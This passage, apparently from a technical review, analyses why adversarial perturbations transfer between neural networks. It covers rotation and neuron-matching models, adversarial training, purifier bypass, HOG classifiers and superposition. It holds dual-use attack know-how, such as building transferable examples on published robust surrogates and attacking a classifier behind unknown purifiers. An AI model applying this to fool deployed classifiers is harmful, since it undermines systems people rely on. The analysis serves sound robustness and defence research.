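For a ratio of 0.2 or more in either direction, this gives an upper bound of $2e^{-10.22}$, or about 7 in 100,000. The exact probability is closer to 5 in a million.

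The result for images follows from the assumption that both networks compute the same function. Real networks don't, so the proof can't explain why adversarial images transfer between them, or why they often fail to. The result for activations is more informative, because it shows that a perturbation added to activations can fail to transfer even between networks that give the same output for every image.

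### Ten ResNet-18 networks

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, and each reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers optimised universal perturbations, which use the same values for every image, on either the pixels or the activations of several hidden layers. They then applied each perturbation at the same place in the other networks.

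The image perturbations fooled the other networks about as often as the one they were built on, or slightly less often. On the network they were built on, the representation-space perturbations were as successful as well-known image attacks, but they failed on the other networks, except occasionally when added at the first layer. The later version of the paper reports the same failure for ImageNet classifiers.

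The networks had the same architecture and training data, which favoured transfer. The failure is consistent with the random-rotation model, but it would also occur if the networks had learned the same neurons in a different order. Each network starts from its own random weights, so neuron 17 need not have the same function in two networks.

If the victim were an exact copy of the surrogate with its neurons shuffled, the expected fraction of the harm that survives in the one-layer model would be $m^2/s$, where $m$ is the average output weight and $s$ is the average squared weight. For example, if half the weights are 3 and half are −1, then $m = 1$, $s = 5$ and the fraction is 0.2. If the positive and negative weights balance, $m$ and the expected fraction are both 0, as with a random rotation. Shuffling alone could therefore explain the experiment.

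The occasional transfer at the first layer may be due to chance, because that layer has only 64 channels. The expected size of the ratio is about 0.10 for 64 dimensions, nearly three times as large as for 512, so more harm would survive by chance. Similar early filters wouldn't be enough to explain the transfer, because the filters would also have to be in the same order for a representation-space perturbation to transfer.

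The failures may have another cause besides misalignment. A representation-space perturbation can produce combinations of activations that no image would, and the later layers of different networks may respond to these combinations differently. A useful control would be to record how an adversarial image changes the surrogate's activations and add exactly that change to the victim's. If the image transferred but the added change did not, misalignment would be the likely cause.

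Gupta and colleagues also suggest that randomly permuting a network's weights might work as a defence. The owner can reorder the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing any prediction. But because the predictions stay the same, reordering doesn't protect against adversarial images.

### Restoring transfer by aligning the layers

In the same paper's tests on language and vision-language models, perturbations added to internal representations also mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, but they did transfer when the models' activations were closely aligned.

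*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) shows that a fitted map can provide the alignment. The experiments used steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour when added to its activations, for example by making its text less toxic. The researchers fitted a linear map between the vectors that two models use to turn their final activations into words. They then passed a steering vector from one model through the map and added the result to the other model's activations.

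In most cases, the transferred vector had a similar effect to the original. Vectors from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 transferred to the 8-billion version. These models have hidden layers of different sizes, so the original vectors couldn't have been added directly to the larger model. The fitted map converts them, just as the rotation converts (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6) in the two-neuron example. However, the models belong to one family, which may make a good map easier to find.

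### Why feature-level attacks can still transfer

A feature-level attack still gives the victim model an image, and the victim computes activations from that image in its own feature space. This is true even of P2FA, which starts by changing the surrogate model's activations directly.

The proof can be extended to these attacks. Let $\Delta = \phi(x') - \phi(x)$ be the change that an adversarial image causes in the surrogate's hidden layer. In the victim, the same image causes a change of $Q^{-1}\Delta$. If $Q$ is a rotation, the main feature-level losses have exactly the same value in both networks:

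- NRDM maximises the length of $\Delta$, and a rotation preserves lengths.
- ILA maximises the dot product of two feature changes. Both changes rotate together, so the dot product stays the same.
- FIA minimises a sum of activations weighted by gradients. The victim's gradients rotate along with its activations, so the weighted sum is unchanged.

The same is true of Inkawhich's Activation Attack, because the victim computes its own activations for both the altered and target images, and the distance between them is the same as in the surrogate. None of these losses requires neurons in one network to match those in the other.

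This also applies to an attack on one neuron. Suppose an adversarial image changes a single surrogate neuron by 10 and leaves the other 511 unchanged. A random rotation would spread this change over the victim's neurons, typically changing each by about 0.44. Although the victim has no counterpart to the attacked neuron, the image does the same harm because the small changes add up in the next layer. High transfer alone therefore doesn't establish the claim in *NAT* that neurons provide "a common basis for transferability".

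Real networks compute different functions, so an adversarial example can transfer between them only if they have something in common. The image has to move the victim's activations in a direction that pushes its later layers toward a wrong label. That direction may involve a single neuron or a mixture of hundreds.

### Nonlinearities favour particular axes

The proof assumes for convenience that networks differ by a random rotation, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than that. Most rotations are also impossible in networks that use ReLU, because a random rotation would make about half of the activations negative, and a ReLU layer cannot output negative values.

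Rotating the values before the ReLU doesn't work either, because the ReLU then destroys different information. Suppose two images produce the values $(1, -1)$ and $(2, -1)$. After the ReLU they are $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, so later layers can tell the images apart. Rotating the values by 90 degrees, as before, gives $(-1, -1)$ and $(-1, -2)$. The ReLU turns both into $(0, 0)$, so later layers can no longer tell the images apart.

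*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which linear transformations can pass through an activation function without losing information. For ReLU, the only ones are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that GELU and SiLU, two smoother functions common in newer networks, allow only reordering.

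Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed the values going into one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling of its channels than after a random rotation.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) made the test harder by rotating and freezing one layer after another, retraining the rest each time. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The first few layers tolerated rotation better than the later ones.

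The favoured axes also affect what single neurons represent. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many neurons in a layer of ResNet-50 matched a labelled visual concept, and found that the count fell as they rotated the layer's axes further. When they removed the ReLU from the layer's output and retrained the network, rotation no longer lowered the count, although far fewer neurons matched a concept to begin with. This qualifies Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random mixtures of neurons look as meaningful as single neurons.

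A random rotation is therefore a poor model of how two ReLU classifiers differ, and a reordering of neurons is an incomplete one. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found that single neurons match across networks better than chance, but Brown and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds don't learn the same axes. The figure of 0.035 is best read as an illustration of how misalignment can destroy transfer, not as an estimate for ResNet-18.

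### Layers where rotation fits better

Some layers have no elementwise nonlinearity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Multiplying them all by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, gives an identical model with different axes, as in the proof. The paper says such a layer has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing encourages features to line up with single neurons. A layer with a ReLU does have a privileged basis, but its features still may not line up with single neurons.

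Many transformers also have a residual stream, a running total of activations to which each layer adds its output. It has no activation function of its own, so rotation is a more natural model there than in a ResNet, though still an imperfect one. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* finds that layer normalisation, which rescales activations in most transformers, also breaks rotational symmetry. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the preferred axes of layer normalisation to the separate gain it applies to each coordinate.

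How an attacker could make a representation-space perturbation transfer between two networks depends on whether their neurons differ only in order or are mixed more broadly. To test this, an experimenter could pair the channels of two ResNet-18 networks by their responses to ordinary images, reorder a perturbation from the first network to match, and add it to the second. If the networks had mostly learned the same channels in a different order, the reordered perturbation should regain much of its harmful effect. If only a full linear map restored that effect, the networks would have similar information spread differently across their neurons.

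## Whether different networks share the features that are attacked

If an attack transfers, the surrogate and the victim have something in common, but "sharing features" can mean several things. In the strongest sense, for each neuron the attacker disturbs in the surrogate, the victim has one that responds to the same images. In a weaker sense, the two hidden layers have matching subspaces, meaning they contain the same information but mix it differently across their neurons. In the weakest sense, both networks only change their output when the same pattern appears in the image.

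Suppose the surrogate has one neuron for stripes, with activation $s$, and one for circles, with activation $c$. A victim with matching neurons has the same two neurons, perhaps in a different order. A victim with a matching subspace might instead have neurons with activations $s + c$ and $2s + c$. Neither neuron responds only to stripes, but subtracting the first activation from the second gives $s$. If an adversarial image raises $s$ by 10 and leaves $c$ unchanged, one activation rises by 10 in the first victim, while both rise in the second, by 10 and 20.

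| Claim | On ordinary images | When an image disturbs one surrogate neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Matching neurons | One victim neuron rises and falls with the surrogate neuron | That victim neuron changes most |
| Matching subspaces | A weighted sum of victim neurons rises and falls with it | Several victim neurons change in predictable proportions |
| Same image patterns only | No victim neuron or weighted sum needs to follow it | The victim's output changes, by whatever route |

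Each claim in the table implies the ones below it if the victim's later layers use the attacked features. A high success rate therefore supports only the weakest claim, as the rotation proof also showed. Evidence for the stronger claims has to come from the victim's hidden layers.

### Looking for matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning*, an early direct comparison, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained networks of the same design from different random starting weights and showed them the same images. They computed the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in another, then paired the neurons to make the correlations as high as possible. Only some neurons had close counterparts in the other networks. They also found groups of neurons that spanned the same subspace in several networks, although the individual neurons within each group differed.

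That result gives broader support for matching subspaces than for matching neurons. The findings of Khosla and Williams and of Brown and colleagues on image classifiers are consistent with this.

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for matching neurons in much more varied networks, including classifiers, networks trained without labels and networks that generate images. The researchers generated pictures, recorded where in each picture every neuron (here a channel) responded, and compared these response maps between networks. They kept the pairs in which each neuron was among the other's closest matches. They found such pairs across different architectures and training tasks, and the paired neurons often responded to recognisable parts of objects.

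The search was designed to find matches, so it shows that common neurons exist but provides little information about the many neurons without a counterpart. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five language models that differed only in their random seed, and found that 1% to 5% of neurons responded consistently to the same text in all of them. The proportion may be higher in image classifiers, but the result shows that networks can have a few striking matches even when the large majority of their neurons have none.

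These studies compared responses to unaltered inputs. They did not test whether an adversarial image that disturbs one neuron also disturbs its match, so they can't show that attacks transfer because of matching neurons.

### The channels that transfer best from VGG-16

Channel selection in *NAT* is a less direct test. *NAT* ranked the 512 briefly trained generators, one per channel, with three held-out models and published the 40 best channels for each model.

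If the rankings were unrelated, two lists of 40 would have about three channels in common ($40 \times 40 / 512 = 3.1$). The actual overlaps are much larger:

| Held-out models | Channels in both top 40s | Channels in both top tens |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 | 32 | 6 |
| DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-152 and VGG-16 | 20 | 2 |

Eighteen channels appear in all three lists, and the two best channels, 250 and 94, are the same for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152. The smaller overlap with VGG-16's list may not mean much, since nearly all the generators fool VGG-16 and small differences decide which ones reach the top 40.

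One explanation is that DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 both rely on the features that these VGG-16 channels detect. Attacking a channel for a feature that only VGG-16 uses would then have little effect on either network, so the same channels would rank highest for both.

But every channel in the lists belongs to VGG-16, so the lists show which of its channels lead to damaging textures, not whether the other networks have similar channels. The rankings could agree just because some textures are stronger than others. All the perturbations have the same limit of 10, but a coarse, high-contrast pattern can survive filtering and pooling when a finer one fades. A generator that happened to produce such a pattern would do well against almost any network, even if the networks had no matching neurons.

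The individual fooling rates count against the simplest version of this explanation, that some textures are stronger against every network. If that were true, the same textures should work best on all the victims. *NAT* reports each victim's fooling rates for the fully trained generators of the 20 channels that ranked highest on DenseNet-121. The rates on ResNet-152 have a correlation of 0.66 with those on DenseNet-121, but only 0.06 with those on SqueezeNet. For example, the generator for channel 336 fools SqueezeNet on 95.2% of images and ResNet-152 on 75.7%, while the generator for channel 94 fools them on 83.0% and 90.7%. These correlations come from only 20 channels, all of which had already done well on DenseNet-121, so they could be different over all 512.

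How well a texture works therefore depends on the victim network, and textures affect two victims more similarly when their designs are similar. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, for instance, both have connections that skip over layers, while SqueezeNet 1.1, the version used here, has none. Related networks might respond alike because they have matching neurons, or merely because they filter images in similar ways and so react to textures of similar coarseness.

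Choosing the channels with a network related to the one under attack also seems to help, but almost all of the advantage came from one of the three tasks, so it is not a general pattern. The nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers all derive from ResNets. After 40 queries, their accuracy was 9.5% when ResNet-152 had selected the channels, compared with 13.6% for DenseNet-121 and 14.6% for VGG-16.

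A better test would use ordinary photographs to find each VGG-16 channel's closest match in DenseNet-121, then run the adversarial images through DenseNet-121. If matching neurons explain the ranking, the best generators should belong to channels with close matches, and they should disturb those matches more than they disturb other DenseNet-121 channels. The experimenter could also rank the 512 generators by how much they damage a classifier with no learned features. A similar top 40 in that ranking would favour the explanation that some textures are strong in general.

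### Transfer between adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training requires a network to give the right label despite small perturbations, so the network has to rely less on patterns that those perturbations can alter. If this leaves fewer usable patterns, separately trained networks may end up relying on more of the same ones.

In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) reported direct evidence of features shared between networks. They built images that reproduced one network's internal response to a photograph but kept as little else of the photograph as possible, then showed these images to other networks. Ordinary networks with different architectures were less similar than standard measures suggest, but similarity increased with adversarial robustness.

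In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested how adversarial training affects transfer. They adversarially trained 36 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, with a perturbation limit of 2, and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. They used the MIG attack, with a limit of 16, to build adversarial examples on four small surrogates of each type, then tested the examples on eight larger victims of each type. The table shows the victims' average accuracy, so lower values mean better transfer.

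| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks on both kinds of victim. The effect held across architectures but was greatest within the same architecture family. When the surrogate and victims were all adversarially trained convolutional networks, the victims' accuracy fell to 9.02%.

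To explain this, Awad and colleagues used integrated gradients to map which parts of an image influenced the prediction. For an ostrich image, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on patches of feathers and background. They conclude that adversarially trained networks learn to focus on the same meaningful regions, so an attack on those regions works on all of them. However, the maps cover only a few images and show regions rather than neurons.

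These low accuracies are partly unrelated to transfer, because adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on clean images. The 36 networks scored between 50% and 72% before any attack. The attack limit of 16 is also eight times the limit these networks were trained to resist. Direct attacks with a limit of only 5 left every network with less than 13% accuracy.

### Measuring what small changes affect

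Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object to the usual perturbation limit of 16 because a change that large can spoil the image for many networks, whether or not they are sensitive to the same changes. They used a limit of 4 in their main tests and counted only images that every network labelled correctly before the attack.

They also compared the networks' sensitivities directly. For each colour value of each pixel, they computed the gradient of the loss and recorded its sign as +1 or −1, or recorded 0 if its size was below a small threshold. The resulting sensitivity map shows how the attacker should change each value to increase the loss. They measured the similarity of two maps by their cosine, as BIA does for activations. For example, the four-value maps $(+1, 0, -1, +1)$ and $(+1, 0, -1, -1)$ agree on two of the three sensitive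 values and disagree on the third, so their similarity is $1/3$.

The experiment used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four architectures: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. Averaged over 100 images, the similarity was near zero between two ordinary networks and between an ordinary and an adversarially trained one, but consistently positive between two adversarially trained networks. Transfer success followed the same pattern after the researchers divided each rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same victim, to adjust for how hard that victim is to fool.

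The adjustment matters because few examples transferred in absolute terms. With PGD, examples built on one adversarially trained network fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, and examples built on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary networks 2.8% of the time. A direct PGD attack fools almost any ordinary network, but it fooled the adversarially trained ones only 14% to 42% of the time. Between adversarially trained networks, transferred examples succeeded about 18% as often as direct attacks.

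Sharing an architecture was not enough to make examples transfer well. Examples built on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and the reverse attack succeeded 5.6% of the time. The similarity measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that an adversarially trained surrogate concentrates the perturbation on a few meaningful regions that ordinary networks also use, while an ordinary surrogate spreads it over details that an adversarially trained victim does not use.

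Two networks can share a sensitivity even when the cosine similarity between their maps is near zero. Suppose the victim's loss is linear, all its gradients have the same size and neither map contains zeros. The cosine is then the share of the greatest possible rise in the victim's loss that the surrogate's perturbation achieves. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so two unrelated maps would typically have a cosine about 0.003 above or below zero. A cosine of 0.03 would look like zero on a chart, but the victim's loss would rise ten times as much as it typically would by chance. With a large enough perturbation, even this small effect could change a label.

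This may help explain the results at a limit of 16. PGD examples built on the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, even though the sensitivity maps of the two kinds of network barely agree. Examples built on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three only 6.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues warn, based on the high figure, that large limits overstate shared sensitivity. The figure could also mean that the maps miss some of what the networks share, because the maps describe only very small changes around the clean image.

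The researchers also argue that transfer between adversarially trained networks comes from the networks themselves, not from clever attacks. Their evidence is that PGD transferred about as well as OPS, one of the strongest attacks on ordinary networks, with success rates of 5.8% and 5.9%. But the OPS examples were much less effective on their own surrogates. Those built on the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, for example, fooled it 4.4% of the time and ResNet-50 8.8% of the time. At a limit of 16, OPS transferred clearly better than PGD, at 48.5% against 37.2%, so the design of the attack still makes a difference.

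A similar pattern appeared in vision-language models that used the same language model with different image encoders. Examples built on the ordinary CLIP encoder succeeded at most 0.6% of the time on three adversarially trained encoders. Between the adversarially trained encoders, success rates were 6.0% to 11.8%, close to the 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. The three encoders have the same architecture and began as versions of CLIP, so they probably have more in common than networks trained separately from scratch.

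### What this means for defence

Both studies conclude that defenders should judge a robust network by more than how well it resists attack. Organisations often publish robust models, and an attacker can use one as the surrogate for a private system trained in a similar way. Keeping the private system's weights secret then gives less protection than its owner might expect. Switching at random between several robust networks also helps less if one adversarial example fools them all. Wang and colleagues recommend training defences to have different sensitivities, and Awad and colleagues recommend also testing how well each robust model works as a surrogate.

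The two studies disagree, however, about whether adversarially trained or ordinary networks are more vulnerable to examples made on adversarially trained surrogates. In the December 2025 results, these examples left adversarially trained victims with 13.16% accuracy and ordinary victims with 26.58%. In the July 2026 results, the ordinary networks were more vulnerable. With the adversarially trained Swin-B as the surrogate and a limit of 16, PGD fooled the ordinary ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B 72.8% of the time on average, compared with 36.4% for the adversarially trained versions of the same networks.

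The difference in robustness probably accounts for much of this. When Awad and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained ResNet-50 directly with a limit of 4, its accuracy fell from 60.59% to 13.21%, a loss of 78% of its correct predictions. In the July 2026 study, a direct attack with the same limit changed 32% of another adversarially trained ResNet-50's correct predictions. The second test used images that were easy for all the networks, but the gap is large. Strong adversarial training still seems to protect a network from attacks built on related networks, even though it makes those attacks relatively more likely to transfer.

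The risk looks greater for purifiers, which try to clean an image before a classifier labels it. Wang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 behind eight different purifiers, including JPEG compression, blurring and diffusion models. They optimised the image against their own simple diffusion purifier followed by the same ResNet-50. At a limit of 4, their attack succeeded 79.5% of the time on average across the eight purifiers, compared with 16.5% for an attack that ignored purification.

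All the systems had the same classifier, which the attacker could inspect. The result therefore shows that an attacker who knows the classifier doesn't need to know which purifier protects it. It is little evidence about an attacker who knows neither.

### Classifiers with no learned features to match

A classifier built on hand-designed features gives a cleaner test of the weakest claim, because it has no learned neurons that could match the surrogate's. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues used the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a standard way of describing images before deep learning, in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026).

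HOG converts the image to greyscale and computes the direction and strength of the change in brightness at each pixel. It then divides the image into small square cells and, within each cell, adds up the strengths for each range of directions. The main configuration uses 64 cells and six ranges of directions, so HOG reduces each image to 384 numbers. A simple classifier learns to label images from these numbers.

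The researchers made adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 images using single-step FGSM and ten-step PGD, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. They tested them on four kinds of classifier and eight configurations, one of which differed only in its larger perturbation limit. With a limit of 4, FGSM lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. For comparison, the same attack lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network, from 90% to about 77%, a relative drop of 14%.

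Hsain and colleagues appear to have attacked the same images on which they trained the classifiers, so these figures may not show that adversarial examples transfer better to hand-designed features than to another neural network. Some classifiers largely memorise their training images, and any small change to those images can make the classifiers misclassify them. The table compares accuracy on those images with accuracy in cross-validation, which tests a classifier on clean images it has not seen. All the results are for the main configuration.

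| Classifier | Unseen clean images | Training images | With FGSM | With PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |

The nearest-neighbours classifier finds the three training images most like the new one and takes their most common label. It was more accurate on the attacked images than on clean images it had not seen, so its drop from 54.3% to 30.4% is consistent with losing the benefit of memorisation. Much the same is true of the kernel support vector machine. The linear support vector machine, which takes a weighted sum of the 384 numbers for each class, was the only one that had memorised hardly anything, so the fall of about a third in its accuracy is much better evidence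 of transfer.

FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 comparisons. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits to the high-level features of VGG-16, while FGSM disturbs the edges that HOG records. The difference could also come from FGSM's larger perturbations. FGSM also transferred better to AlexNet, so the result isn't specific to hand-designed features.

A control with random noise would help here too. HOG records faint edges in flat parts of an image, and any noise as large as the attack's could change the directions of those edges. If random pixel changes of 4 lowered the linear classifier's accuracy nearly as much as FGSM did, the experiment would show that HOG is fragile, not that it has anything in common with VGG-16.

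If the drop remains with that control, some transfer must be possible without matching learned neurons. But HOG's ranges of directions resemble the edge filters that many convolutional networks learn in their first layer, so an attack could still transfer through a feature that the network learned and a person designed into HOG. The experiment also tested only untargeted attacks on the output label. Trying to make the linear classifier choose a particular wrong class, or attacking deep channels of VGG-16 one at a time, would show how far this kind of transfer extends.

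### The same data, or the same patterns in the data

Two networks may behave alike because they learned from the same images and labels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, listed 18 earlier attacks and found that researchers had tested all of them on victims whose labels overlapped with the surrogate's. For 16 of the attacks, the training data overlapped too. Jalwana and colleagues argue that well-trained networks represent the same data in similar ways even when their weights differ, so these tests overstate how well an attack would transfer to a truly unknown system.

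To reduce the overlap, the researchers collected about two million images from Flickr and Google for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and trained surrogates on small subsets of these classes. The simplest surrogates only detected whether an image belonged to one class. Generators trained against these surrogates produced perturbations that lowered the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet classifiers by between 10.7% and 20.5% on average, depending on the generator and how the researchers used it.

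Some transfer therefore remained when the surrogate had learned a much narrower task from separately collected images. The two collections could still share some photographs, because ImageNet's also came from the web. But the finding is consistent with the experiments on victims with no labels in common, which controlled the images more closely. Shared data can increase transfer without being its only cause.

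Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain many faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They propose that networks trained only for accuracy will use these "non-robust features", and that an adversarial example transfers when both networks rely on the same ones.

Their main experiment works as follows:

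1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as a cat.
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". It still looks like a dog to a person.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", and repeat this for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled images, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

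On CIFAR-10, the new network labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real cats. The researchers repeated the training with several architectures, using perturbations made on a ResNet-50. As the theory predicts, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from these perturbations.

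This supports the claim that networks react to the same image patterns, though their neurons need not match, because different networks can detect the same pattern in different ways. It also explains why examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 rarely fool an adversarially trained one, which has learned not to use patterns that small changes can reverse.

The near-zero similarity between ordinary networks is harder to explain. If they all relied on the same non-robust features, their sensitivity maps should agree at least somewhat. Each network may use a different subset of a very large number of such features, or the overlap may be too small to see in the averages. Ilyas and colleagues also worked mainly with much smaller images and fewer classes, where fewer such features are available.

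### Features that interfere with one another

Another explanation involves superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The network can usually still tell the features apart because only a few are active in any one image. But each active feature adds a little to the readings of the others, and an attacker can exploit this interference.

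Suppose a layer of two neurons stores three features, "wheel", "fur" and "leaf", in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{wheel} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{fur} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \text{leaf} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the network measures a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. An image of a wheel gives the activations $(1, 0)$ and a wheel reading of 1. If the attacker adds faint patterns that activate the fur and leaf features by 0.5 each, the activations become $(0.5, 0)$ and the wheel reading falls to 0.5, even though the wheel itself is unchanged. In a layer with a separate neuron for each feature, the same patterns would leave the wheel reading at 1.

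*Toy Models of Superposition* found that small networks became much more vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition increased. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to transfer in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, arguing that networks with similar training arrange their features in similar ways, so the same combinations interfere in each. Their most controlled evidence also comes from small artificial networks, and they ran further tests on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

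Interference could transfer between networks without any matching neurons, because it depends on the angles between features, which a rotation preserves. But both networks must place the same features close together or in opposite directions. The theory of non-robust features predicts that the patterns an attack adds should be evidence for the wrong class in real images, whereas under interference, fur and leaves could lower the wheel reading even if they never helped to predict the wrong class.

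Attacks might transfer because of interference between features or because of patterns in the images themselves. To test this, an experimenter could estimate the directions of many features in a surrogate and several victims, and use the angles between those directions to predict which added patterns would lower a given reading in each victim. If attacks transferred mainly to victims with angles similar to the surrogate's, interference would be the better explanation. If they transferred just as well to victims with different angles, patterns in the images would be the more likely cause.
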